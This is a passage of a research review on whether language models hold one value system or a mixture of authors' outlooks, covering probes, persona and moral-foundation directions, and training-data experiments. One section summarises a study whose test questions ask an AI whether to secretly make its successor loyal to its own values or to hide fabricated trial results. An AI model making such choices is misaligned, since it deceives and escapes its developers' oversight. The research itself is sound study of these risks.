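Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, embedded the choices in writing tasks, such as a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They tested five models, none of which they describe as a base model. The broad order of outcomes across categories held, but the order within categories often changed, and the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A single value system should stay the same across genres, so only the broad order is evidence for one.

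None of this means the coherence is an illusion. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. It does cast doubt on whether such preferences guide what a model does.

The only test of a base model is in *Incoherent Values?* by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026). They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model should choose a more desirable version over a given alternative at least as often as a less desirable one. A curve of these choice rates passes their strict test if it never falls across the seven versions.

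GLM-4.5 Base passed on 10.1% of its curves, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained GLM-4.5 without reasoning. The scoring exaggerates this difference in coherence. The researchers scored the base model from its token probabilities and the other models from repeated answers at temperature zero. Those answers were often the same at every version, which produces a flat curve, and flat curves pass. Probabilities rarely tie, so a base model fails if there is even a small dip. The base model's pass rate was still far above chance, since seven values in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries. Its choices also followed a significant trend on 87.4% of its curves, so its preferences had a clear direction with many small reversals.

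The mixture account can explain the reversals. Suppose that improving a religious outcome raises the probability of choosing it from 0.80 to 0.85 for believers and from 0.30 to 0.35 for unbelievers. If the original wording suits believers and gives them a weight of 0.7, the average probability is 0.65. If the new wording gives them a weight of only 0.5, the average falls to 0.60, even though both groups are more likely to choose the improved outcome.

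If this is right, reversals should be most common where writers disagree. Across the nine configurations without reasoning, Ajayi and colleagues found that 68% of curves passed on outcomes about life and species, 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. They interpret these differences as a faithful copy of real disagreement in the training text. The results are the clearest evidence so far that language models are most coherent on clear-cut questions, although eight of the nine configurations were post-trained.

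### Verdicts without a speaker

There is little evidence about what moral verdicts a base model produces when the prompt names no speaker. The base models' low scores in Alizadeh and colleagues' direct test do not settle the question, because the test used an elaborate prompt that induces assistant-like behaviour, which made the speaker a helpful assistant even though it was not named. Wen and colleagues found that the same method often did no better than chance on arithmetic and common misconceptions too, so such scores reflect the task format more than the model's morals.

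Documents that consist of a bare question have their own typical authors, so leaving out the context does not produce an average of all contexts. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, all five models ranked countries of the Global North higher when given the bare question than they did on average across the tasks.

An average may also not match anyone's actual views. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for every country sat close together near the middle of the scale, far from the real countries' scores. Majorities can mislead in the same way. Suppose that three equally common authors judge three acts: leaving the family shop, selling the house and missing the funeral. The first condemns leaving the shop and selling the house, the second condemns selling the house and missing the funeral, and the third condemns leaving the shop and missing the funeral.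 Two of the three condemn each act, so a researcher who asks about each act separately and takes the most probable answer will get "wrong" three times, even though each author condemns only two of the acts.

ICM would not make this mistake. Once two of the acts are labeled "wrong", the model can predict with certainty that the author accepts the remaining one, so the search would return the complete outlook of one real author. It could return any of three such outlooks, because all of them have a perfect score.

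## Measurements inside the network

A network might have a default moral outlook that it corrects accurately for other speakers, or it might have no default. Prompting experiments can't distinguish these cases, but the numbers the network computes while reading might differ between them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found patterns in those numbers that correspond to a speaker's politics, character traits such as cruelty, the Assistant, and the moral foundations.

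### From two sets of texts to a direction

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts. The simplest method takes two sets of texts that differ in the concept and subtracts their average activations:

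$$v=\bar{h}^{+}-\bar{h}^{-}$$

Suppose a network's activation for each token had only two numbers. If the average activation is (5, 2) for texts by strict speakers and (1, 2) for texts by lenient speakers, the difference is (4, 0), so the strictness direction runs along the first number. A new text with an activation of (4, 7) scores 4 in this direction, closer to the strict average of 5 than to the lenient average of 1.

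The method picks up any difference between the two sets, so if the strict texts were also longer, the direction would partly measure length. Researchers therefore match the sets as closely as they can on everything except the concept. They compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

A linear probe is a related method for concepts that have a numerical score. The probe multiplies each number in the activation $x_i$ by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict the score $y_i$. Fitting finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

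$$\sum_i (y_i-\theta^{\top}x_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the second term discourages large weights. With thousands of weights and a few hundred texts, a probe can fit almost anything, so the test is how well it predicts scores for texts it was not fitted on.

A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model generates text. If adding a "conservative" direction makes the text more conservative, and adding a random direction of the same length does not, the "conservative" direction has a causal effect on the output.

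### A direction for the speaker's politics

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, applied all of these steps to American politics. They used Vicuna 7B and the post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, none of which is a base model. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and ended the text with "In 2019, [name] said that". They then fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of these heads. The probes predicted a standard score for each politician's voting record, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

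Kim and colleagues fitted the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. In each model, the best head's ranking of the unseen politicians had a correlation of about 0.85 with their scores. Shuffling the scores among the politicians lowered the correlation to about 0.15. More flexible, nonlinear probes did no better on the whole, which suggests that the information is encoded linearly.

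These correlations don't show that the models place politicians on a graded scale. If the two parties were equal in size and their scores didn't overlap, which was roughly true of that Congress, a probe that detected only the party would still have a rank correlation of 0.87. A better test is whether the same probes work on speakers with no party. Kim and colleagues used them, without refitting, to rank 400 news outlets by political slant, and the correlations with human ratings were between 0.72 and 0.80.

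They then had the models write short statements on nine issues, each beginning "I believe that", while steering the models. Stronger steering in the conservative direction produced more conservative statements, with correlations of 0.61 for Llama and about 0.4 for the other two models. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion. A direction fitted to politicians' names therefore changed the positions that the models took in the first person, as one would expect if the speaker's identity and opinions share part of their encoding. But Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that single-axis measures can confound distinct political concepts.

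### Traits that appear early in pretraining

Kim and colleagues' result could be a product of post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, avoided this problem by extracting directions from base models saved during training, using 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B and 15 of the multilingual Apertus 8B. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and call the direction for each trait a persona vector.

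Earlier work had extracted such vectors by telling a chat model what kind of assistant to be. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead wrote descriptions of a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm in one version and is kind in the other. Each prompt followed the description with the start of a scene, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet, and the model continued it. A chat model scored every continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those above 50 out of 100 on both. They then subtracted the average activations for the kind Alex from those for the cruel one to get the vector.

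To steer a model, they replaced the activation $h$ at one layer with

$$h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. The constant $c$ therefore has the same meaning in every version of the model. They usually set it between 0.3 and 0.5 for OLMo-3, which makes the added vector a third to a half as long as a typical activation.

Working vectors for some traits appeared after 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect almost immediately, while the humorous one was still weak at the end of pretraining. Random vectors of the same length, and vectors from the same texts with shuffled labels, had almost no effect. In Apertus, the vectors were present in the earliest public version, 1.4% of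 the way through pretraining.

At the earliest point, the directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, so they changed considerably afterward. Even so, the early OLMo-3 vectors steered the finished post-trained model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as support for the persona selection model's claim that post-training selects among characters formed in pretraining. The evidence from Apertus is more mixed, because evil vectors from most of its pretraining had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

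The researchers also extracted the evil vector in two other ways. One used example dialogues in which a friend or colleague mentions a problem and Alex gives cruel advice, followed by a new dialogue that stops just before Alex's reply. The other used short stories about malicious people. The table shows how much each vector raised the finished base model's average evil score, out of 100. Without steering, the scores were between 1 and 2.

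| Texts used to extract the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Example dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Each vector worked on the other kinds of text, although the effect of the dialogue vector on stories could be due to chance. The scores varied widely, so steering probably made some continuations very cruel and left many unchanged. The three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, so "evil" in this model is several related directions, and the one a researcher finds depends on the kind of text.

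These vectors show that a base model learns very early to represent what a character is like, but they are weaker evidence about its moral judgments. In one steered continuation, Alex tortures and murders people for fun, and the judge model gave the text an evil score of 95. Yet the narrator calls him a psychopath and writes that "He has no conscience." Steering changed the character's behavior while the narrator still described that behavior as a moral defect. One example proves little, but it shows why a rise in the evil score isn't evidence that the model's standards of right and wrong have changed.

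### Directions for moral concerns

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of the moral concerns themselves, comparing the base and post-trained versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each of the five foundations, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios of wrongdoing. Some came from an established set, and a chat model wrote the rest, which people then checked. For comparison, they also collected about 200 breaches of ordinary convention. Each set averaged between 12 and 15 words per scenario. The direction for each foundation was the difference between the average activations on its scenarios and on the breaches of convention.

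Yu and colleagues tested the directions by measuring where human-labelled Reddit posts fell along them. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation scored higher on average than non-moral posts, so pretraining is enough to produce these directions, but the separation was weak. For loyalty, the median base model scored a randomly chosen loyalty post above a non-moral one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Authority, the clearest foundation, reached 61%. They also reported each result at the layer with the greatest separation, which favours a positive finding. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the direction pointed the wrong way at a third of the layers.

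The foundations didn't form the two groups that moral foundations theory describes. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, but sanctity was separate from the other four foundations in 12 of them. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory pairs it with care. A base model can therefore reproduce some of the moral differences between liberals and conservatives without storing morality in the form the theory proposes.

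Steering along these directions changed both base and post-trained models' answers to the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), though some of the changes were very small. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose by 0.41 points per unit of steering. Yu and colleagues steered by at most 0.2 units, a fifth of the size of a typical activation, so the largest increase was about 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The post-trained version's score changed more than three times as much. In the Qwen models, the base versions were instead two to four times as responsive as the post-trained ones.

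Steering the moral directions also changed how the models described their politics, in line with the known association between the binding foundations and conservatism. The mixture over authors predicts this, because a stronger concern with loyalty or authority suggests a conservative author. An intervention that strengthens the concern should therefore also make a conservative self-description more probable.

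Yu and colleagues studied the base version of Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few recognisable features. The features aligned with care included ones for child care and for safety policy. Two rare features aligned with sanctity responded to text about the religious and moral education of Christian children. This suggests that part of what the model represents as sanctity is specific to one religious tradition and the people who write about it.

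These directions identify what kind of wrong a text is about, not whether the model condemns it. A liberal and a conservative both recognise disloyalty but can disagree about how much it matters. Yu and colleagues didn't name a speaker in their scenarios, so they couldn't test whether the speaker changes the directions themselves or only how much each one affects the model's judgment.

### The Assistant among other characters

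Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much wider range of speakers. They had the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including a lawyer, a ghost and a bartender. Each character answered 240 questions under five descriptions of the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over its answers to get one point per character. They then looked for the directions along which the characters differed most.

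In all three models, the main direction ran from dreamlike or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, analysts and consultants. The default Assistant lay near the second group. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activation and that of all the other characters.

Two tests suggest that something like this axis exists before post-training. In the first, the researchers gave the base version of Gemma answers written by the post-trained version, and the main directions in the two versions were nearly identical. This evidence is limited because both versions read the same text, and any competent model would register the differences between a consultant's prose and a ghost's.

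The second test is stronger because the base models wrote the text. Lu and colleagues added the axis from the post-trained models to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the base models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned agreeable traits, such as kindness, more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters that base models have already learned.

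The axis measures a speaker's manner and role better than it measures morals. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the Assistant in Qwen 3 32B, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. The axis still isn't morally neutral, because it moves base models away from religious speakers, who on average judge matters of sanctity more strictly. Lu and colleagues didn't measure whether steering a base model along the axis changes its judgments about sanctity.

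### Whether the speaker and moral content are separate

If a model keeps "who is speaking" separate from "what is wrong", it could use the same moral knowledge for many speakers. This would require a stable encoding of moral content, which OLMo-3 7B seems to have. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) subtracted the average activations for neutral texts from those for moral texts, and compared the resulting directions at 25 points in pretraining and post-training. Their cosine with the fully trained directions was 0.869 after 1,000 steps of pretraining and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and the later stages of post-training left them there. The model learned early to distinguish moral from neutral content, but this doesn't show whether it stores moral content separately from the speaker.

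A direct test would be to extract a direction for a type of speaker from a base model and measure its angle to the moral-foundation directions. But a right angle would be hard to interpret, because nearly all pairs of directions in such a large space are close to right angles. Reblitz-Richardson puts the chance cosine between two unrelated directions in OLMo-3 at 0.012. A near-zero cosine would show only that the speaker direction has no special relationship to the moral ones.

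The answer would also depend on the type of speaker. The Assistant axis mostly reflects manner and role, so it might be nearly at right angles to the moral foundations even in a model that ties other speakers closely to them. A direction for parish newsletter writers might overlap considerably with loyalty and sanctity, because their moral concerns help distinguish them from careers bloggers. Yu and colleagues found a link between moral directions and political self-description, which is a reason to expect such an overlap.

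Even a true separation would not show how the model combines the two kinds of information. Suppose the newsletter writer gives loyalty a weight of 1 and fairness a weight of 0.3, while the careers blogger gives loyalty 0.2 and fairness 1. Leaving the family shop breaches loyalty by 2, and hiring a nephew over a better-qualified stranger breaches fairness by 2. The strength of each speaker's condemnation is the weight multiplied by the size of the breach.

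| Act | Newsletter writer | Careers blogger |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the family shop | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Hiring the nephew | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The newsletter writer condemns the first act more than the blogger does, but the second act less. A network that only added a number for the speaker to a number for the act couldn't produce this table, because changing the speaker would raise or lower both verdicts together. The network has to use the speaker to change the weights it gives to moral concerns. It could do so whether or not it stores the speaker and the moral concerns in directions at right angles, and whether or not one set of weights is its default. Finding the directions at right angles is therefore compatible with a mixture of outlooks, a common core, or a single latent value system.

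The measurements would be more decisive if researchers probed for verdicts and varied the speaker. They could have a base model judge disputed acts, once as a liberal narrator and once as a conservative one, and fit a probe to predict "wrong" or "acceptable" from the activations just before each verdict. If the model had a single value system, the activations might also contain a second verdict that stayed the same under both narrators and differed from what one of them went on to say. Steering along the direction that encodes this second verdict should then shift both narrators' verdicts the same way.

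Such a constant verdict could still reflect the majority view rather than the model's own values, because a model that predicts many authors may keep track of what most people think. Repeating the test in a different genre or language would help distinguish these possibilities, since only the majority view would change with the kind of text. Undisputed acts, such as stealing from the till, would not help because all three accounts predict the same verdict from every speaker.

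## Experiments that change the training text

If a base model's default verdict averages over the authors of its training text, changing the mix of authors should change the verdict. In the family shop example, half the authors write parish newsletters, 30% write advice columns and 20% write careers blogs. A developer could change this text in at least three ways. Adding careers blogs would make their outlook more common. Changing which authors mention salaries would change which outlook a mention of salary makes more likely. Removing all the careers blogs would leave the model unable to represent their outlook. The table shows the probability of "wrong" that the mixture account predicts in each case.

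| Training text | No clue about the author | After a mention of the salary |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Four times as many careers blogs | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Newsletters, not careers blogs, usually mention salaries | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| No careers blogs | 0.71 | 0.63 |

In the last row, more mentions of the salary could never lower the probability below 0.4, the advice columnist's figure.

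The account also predicts that extra careers blogs shouldn't affect a speaker whom the prompt clearly identifies as a newsletter writer, who should still answer "wrong" with probability 0.9. If a single value system influenced every speaker, the newsletter writer's answers would change too. Suppose again that a quarter of each answer comes from the model's own view, and that the new text lowers the model's own probability of "wrong" from 0.8 to 0.4. The newsletter writer's probability would then fall from 0.875 to 0.775, and the careers blogger's from 0.275 to 0.175.

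### How common an outlook is

The most extreme way to change the mix of training text is to train a model on one group's text only. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) did this in *CommunityLM* with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They sorted American Twitter users into Democrats and Republicans by the politicians they followed, and collected about 4.76 million tweets from each side. Then they continued training one copy of GPT-2 on each set. Both copies remained base models.

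The researchers compared the two models with a 2020 ANES survey in which 3,080 Americans rated 30 people and groups, such as Joe Biden, feminists and big business, from 0 to 100. All the tweets were posted on or before the survey's first day. For each person or group, each model completed an opening such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then checked whether the party whose model wrote more positive completions was also the party that gave the higher rating.

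The models picked the right party for 97% of the items, averaged over five runs. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%. The original GPT-2 scored at most 77% when prompted with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". GPT-3 Curie, a larger model that the researchers describe as pretrained, scored 93% with one prompt wording and 83% with the other three.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the generated tweets were word-for-word copies of training tweets. Simply searching the tweets for each name and scoring their tone also gave the right answer for 93% of the items. The models learned the views of people who tweet, who are not typical voters. The Republican model rated the Democratic politician Andrew Yang quite highly, while Republicans in the survey gave him an average of 29 out of 100. The mixture account predicts this mismatch,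 since the model's training text came from Twitter and not from the survey's respondents. The same reasoning would explain why models trained mostly on English text match rich Western countries best.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, made a smaller change to the training text and measured how much it changed each model. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a fill-in-the-blank model, so not strictly a base model), making six versions of each by training on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. The Reddit collections each contained roughly 33 to 47 million tokens after a classifier had removed potentially hateful posts.

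The researchers measured the shift with the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to place a respondent on a social scale and an economic scale, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and GPT-2 wrote a reply that another model classified as agreement or disagreement.

The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news text changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Text from after January 2017, when Donald Trump took office, usually moved the models further from the centre than earlier text did.

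Feng and colleagues take the small shifts as a sign that a pretrained model's leanings are hard to change. They also trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and for longer, but its scores stayed well short of the extremes. That last result isn't strong evidence that the leanings are hard to change, because a score of −10 would require giving the most liberal answer to practically every social question. Few left-leaning Reddit users would do that, so a model that imitated them perfectly would also fall short of −10.

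The prompts may also have hidden some of the change. "Please respond to the following statement" is an unusual way to open a Reddit post, so GPT-2 may have continued it as another kind of document, whose writers' share of the training text had hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues used openings that could begin a tweet, which may be one reason their results were clearer. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the political compass test has been criticized for vague statements, an unclear scoring method and a libertarian bias.

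### Which outlook a cue brings out

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a model connects the outlooks it learns to party labels. They trained a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets and prompted it with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". It chose the right party for 38% to 55% of the items, depending on the prompt, which is no better than guessing. Separate models trained on the same tweets had reached 97% accuracy.

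They suggest that the two sides' opinions cancelled each other out. The mixture account gives a more specific explanation, that partisans rarely start a tweet by naming their party, so the label was weak evidence about which party's tweets to continue. A prompt made of several real Republican tweets would test this, because a model that had learned both outlooks should then write like a Republican. The researchers prompted the combined model only with labels, so this has not been tested.

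*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied a cue that developers care about more, the statement that the speaker is an AI. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. Some models' training text included synthetic articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. The synthetic text made up about 1% of the total.

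They tested the models with 4,174 questions that began with a line such as "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)". Each question described a situation and offered a choice of two actions. In one question, an AI designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the base models chose the bad action, averaged over eight versions of each prompt.

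| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Well-behaved AIs added only at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Tice and colleagues call the quantity they measured an "alignment prior", but define it as the distribution of behaviour when a base model acts as a particular persona. In this report's terms, it is the outlook that a cue brings out, because the prompt already identifies the speaker as an AI.

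Document counts explain only some of these results. The text about AI removed from one model's training data made up 9.3% of the pretraining tokens. If the 1% of synthetic text were added to that 9.3% and every token counted equally, the rate of bad choices would rise from 44.7% to about 50% when the synthetic text shows badly behaved AIs and fall to about 40% when it shows well-behaved ones. The first prediction is almost exactly right, but the second is far above the observed rate of 9.2%.

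One possible reason is that most authors who aren't writing about AI also prefer honesty to secret sabotage. It fits this explanation that the model trained without text about AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. If so, the stories of well-behaved AIs would have reinforced the rest of the corpus, while the stories of badly behaved AIs would have worked against it. That would mean a common core of moral preferences affects even a speaker who isn't human, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

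The models in the last two rows changed more than the models that saw synthetic text throughout training, although they saw one-eleventh as many synthetic tokens (500 million, in a final stage of a billion tokens). How strongly an outlook influences a base model therefore depends on the amount of text and on when the model saw it, and a simple count of authors would leave out the timing.

Tice and colleagues also tried to attach good behaviour to a new cue. They wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was an invented marker that appears nowhere else, trained a model on them, and then told the model that it was that character. It chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. They take this as some evidence that pretraining can shape personas other than an AI assistant, but the comparison is confounded. They had also removed the text about AI from this model's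 training data, which lowers the rate even without the stories. The stories also worked much less well than the synthetic documents, possibly because much of a story is plot and scenery.

The researchers themselves name the study's other limits. The questions were single-turn choices between two options, the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and pretraining cost too much to repeat each run with a different random seed. The base models still differed after identical post-training. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining chose it 21% of the time, also less often than the ordinary version, and the researchers have no firm explanation for this.

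### Whether the model has learned the outlook at all

Removing text in the experiment above did not leave the model without an outlook to draw on. A model with no idea how an AI would behave should choose between two options about equally often, but the filtered model chose the bad action only 31% of the time. It probably fell back on what other speakers would do. On a separate personality test, its answers as an AI came closer to random, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

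It is easier to show that added text can make a new outlook available to a model. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution (a numbered list of moral principles) and had a language model comment on training documents in the first person according to those principles. They inserted each comment at a random point in its document, preceded by a marker that later introduced the Assistant's replies in post-training. The comments averaged 53 tokens and often cited an article of the constitution.

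About 51 million documents, or 10% of the total, received a comment. Half of this text came from documents that a classifier had scored as harmful, and the rest was a random sample of benign ones. But when a stronger model rechecked 975 documents with the most severe score, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% to be benign. So most of the moral comments were about fairly ordinary web text.

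The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. At each size, the researchers compared two baselines with models that saw the comments throughout pretraining, near the end, or both. One baseline trained on the same documents without comments, and the other also ignored the harmful documents. All the models then had the same post-training, so the scores that follow are not those of base models.

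Minder and colleagues tested whether values could reach the Assistant from pretraining alone. For each of five articles, they removed every post-training example that cited it, then gave the model prompts that would normally lead it to cite that article. The model that had seen comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, and it cited four of the five at least sometimes. The baseline without comments had never seen these articles and never cited them.

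So the model learned something in pretraining that post-training didn't teach. But the test measures citations, and a model can cite an article on honesty without being more honest. Better evidence about values comes from dilemmas that neither the comments nor the post-training targeted, such as one in which an AI must report or hide fabricated results in a drug trial. At the larger model size, the model with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the baseline without comments. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining produced no such improvement.

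This appears to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that late text works at least as well, but the tests differ. Their synthetic documents were about the same kind of choice as the questions, while the model had to apply the moral comments to new situations, which may take longer to learn.

Even with the comments, the outlook appeared only with the right cue. In further tests at the smaller size, comments worded in the third person barely raised scores on a test of the constitution compared with no comments. At the larger size, the improvement on the dilemmas depended on post-training examples written in the same reflective voice. After ordinary post-training, the model still had values it had learned for one speaker, but its Assistant didn't express them. Minder and colleagues call the connection between the two "persona binding" and describe it as fragile.

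The researchers also caution that both models are small by commercial standards. On the moral dilemmas, the smaller one did about the same with or without comments. The advantage from comments grew with scale, but model size and the amount of training text increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers had to infer the models' choices from the probabilities of the answers, because the models often hedged or refused when writing freely. They add that their results hold for one configuration of data, architecture and random seed, and that reinforcement learning might undo the binding.

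### Verdicts by speaker

Most of these experiments measure political attitudes or the choices of an AI character. None measures whether adding text by one kind of author changes a base model's moral verdicts for other speakers, so they don't show whether the training changed the mixture of speakers or a value system that affects all of them.

The result closest to a moral verdict concerns hate speech. Feng and colleagues trained their partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same labelled examples and compared how well each recognised hate speech against different groups. The version previously trained on left-leaning Reddit text was more accurate than the right-leaning one on hate speech against Black people (89.8% versus 88.0%) and less accurate on hate speech against white people (85.1% versus 86.9%). What a model classifies as hateful therefore seems to depend slightly on whose text it was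 trained on, even after further training on the same examples. But the pattern wasn't consistent, since the left-leaning version also did better on hate speech against men.

The models that Tice and colleagues released would allow a cleaner test, because they differ only in the text about AI added to their training data. A researcher could have each base model judge the same disputed acts as a parish newsletter writer, as a careers blogger and as an AI. If the added text changed only how a model responds to the cue "You are an AI", each human speaker's verdicts should be the same in every model. If all three speakers became stricter in the models trained on text about well-behaved AIs, the added text would have changed something that the speakers share.

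## What post-training does to the range of outlooks

Post-training adjusts a model further on text, most of which has a single speaker, the Assistant. A base model that has learned to write as newsletter writers, advice columnists and careers bloggers learns to answer as the Assistant by default. This might change only which speaker the model adopts when the prompt names nobody, or it might also make the model worse at writing as anyone else. In dialogue experiments by Kang and colleagues, base models usually wrote more varied replies than their post-trained versions. This suggests some loss of range, but the experiments did not measure moral judgments.

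### Distance from human answers

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, made an early comparison of base models with their post-trained versions. They call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a given population does. The mixture account predicts that a base model will match the people who wrote its training text in this way. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training can weaken the match because it does not reward a model for reproducing the frequencies in a text.

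Researchers gave models from the Llama, Gemma and GPT-3 families multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality inventory. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's, averaged over five prompts. A lower distance means a closer match.

| Model | Distance from US survey answers, base | Post-trained | Distance from personality answers, base | Post-trained |
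|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Post-training moved the answers further from people's in every case except GPT-3 on the personality inventory. That exception is doubtful because Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the two OpenAI models they compared are versions of the same model. The base models' answers were not close to people's either. The Japanese public's answers were at a distance of 0.26 from the American public's, and every base model's answers were further away than that.

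*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a single distance can also hide the loss of a minority view. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three answers, and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The model has misplaced only a tenth of the probability, but it never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose. In Park and colleagues' trolley question, for example, none of text-davinci-003's answers approved of the push, though a minority of people do.

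Post-training may also lead a model to present both sides of a dispute instead of picking one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) gave Llama 2 questions with two opposing answers and used GPT-4 to classify the replies. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat version more often presented both sides, and its replies to the same question were more alike. Asked a hundred times about leaving the family shop, a base model might write 59 condemnations and 41 defences, while the chat version might explain every time that it depends. One chat reply tells a reader more than one base reply, but the hundred chat replies no longer show how opinion divides.

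The researchers also put examples in the base model's prompt to make it behave more like an aligned model, and its answers became more consistent without any change to the network. On the mixture account, the examples are evidence that the speaker is an assistant, and assistants disagree with one another less than people who write web pages do.

### Learning a speaker from earlier answers

Opinion surveys without a named speaker measure only a model's default outlook. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-trained models can still adapt to a particular speaker. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on more than 90 tasks, many of which use answers from individual people. The prompt describes the task and shows some of a person's earlier answers, and the model predicts the next one. A base model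 can infer the speaker's views from those answers, so it doesn't need to follow an instruction to play a part.

In one task, the prompt included up to 21 answers from an individual respondent to the World Values Survey. In the table below, loss is the training penalty on the person's real answer, so lower is better. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right.

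| Model | Loss, base | Loss, post-trained | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
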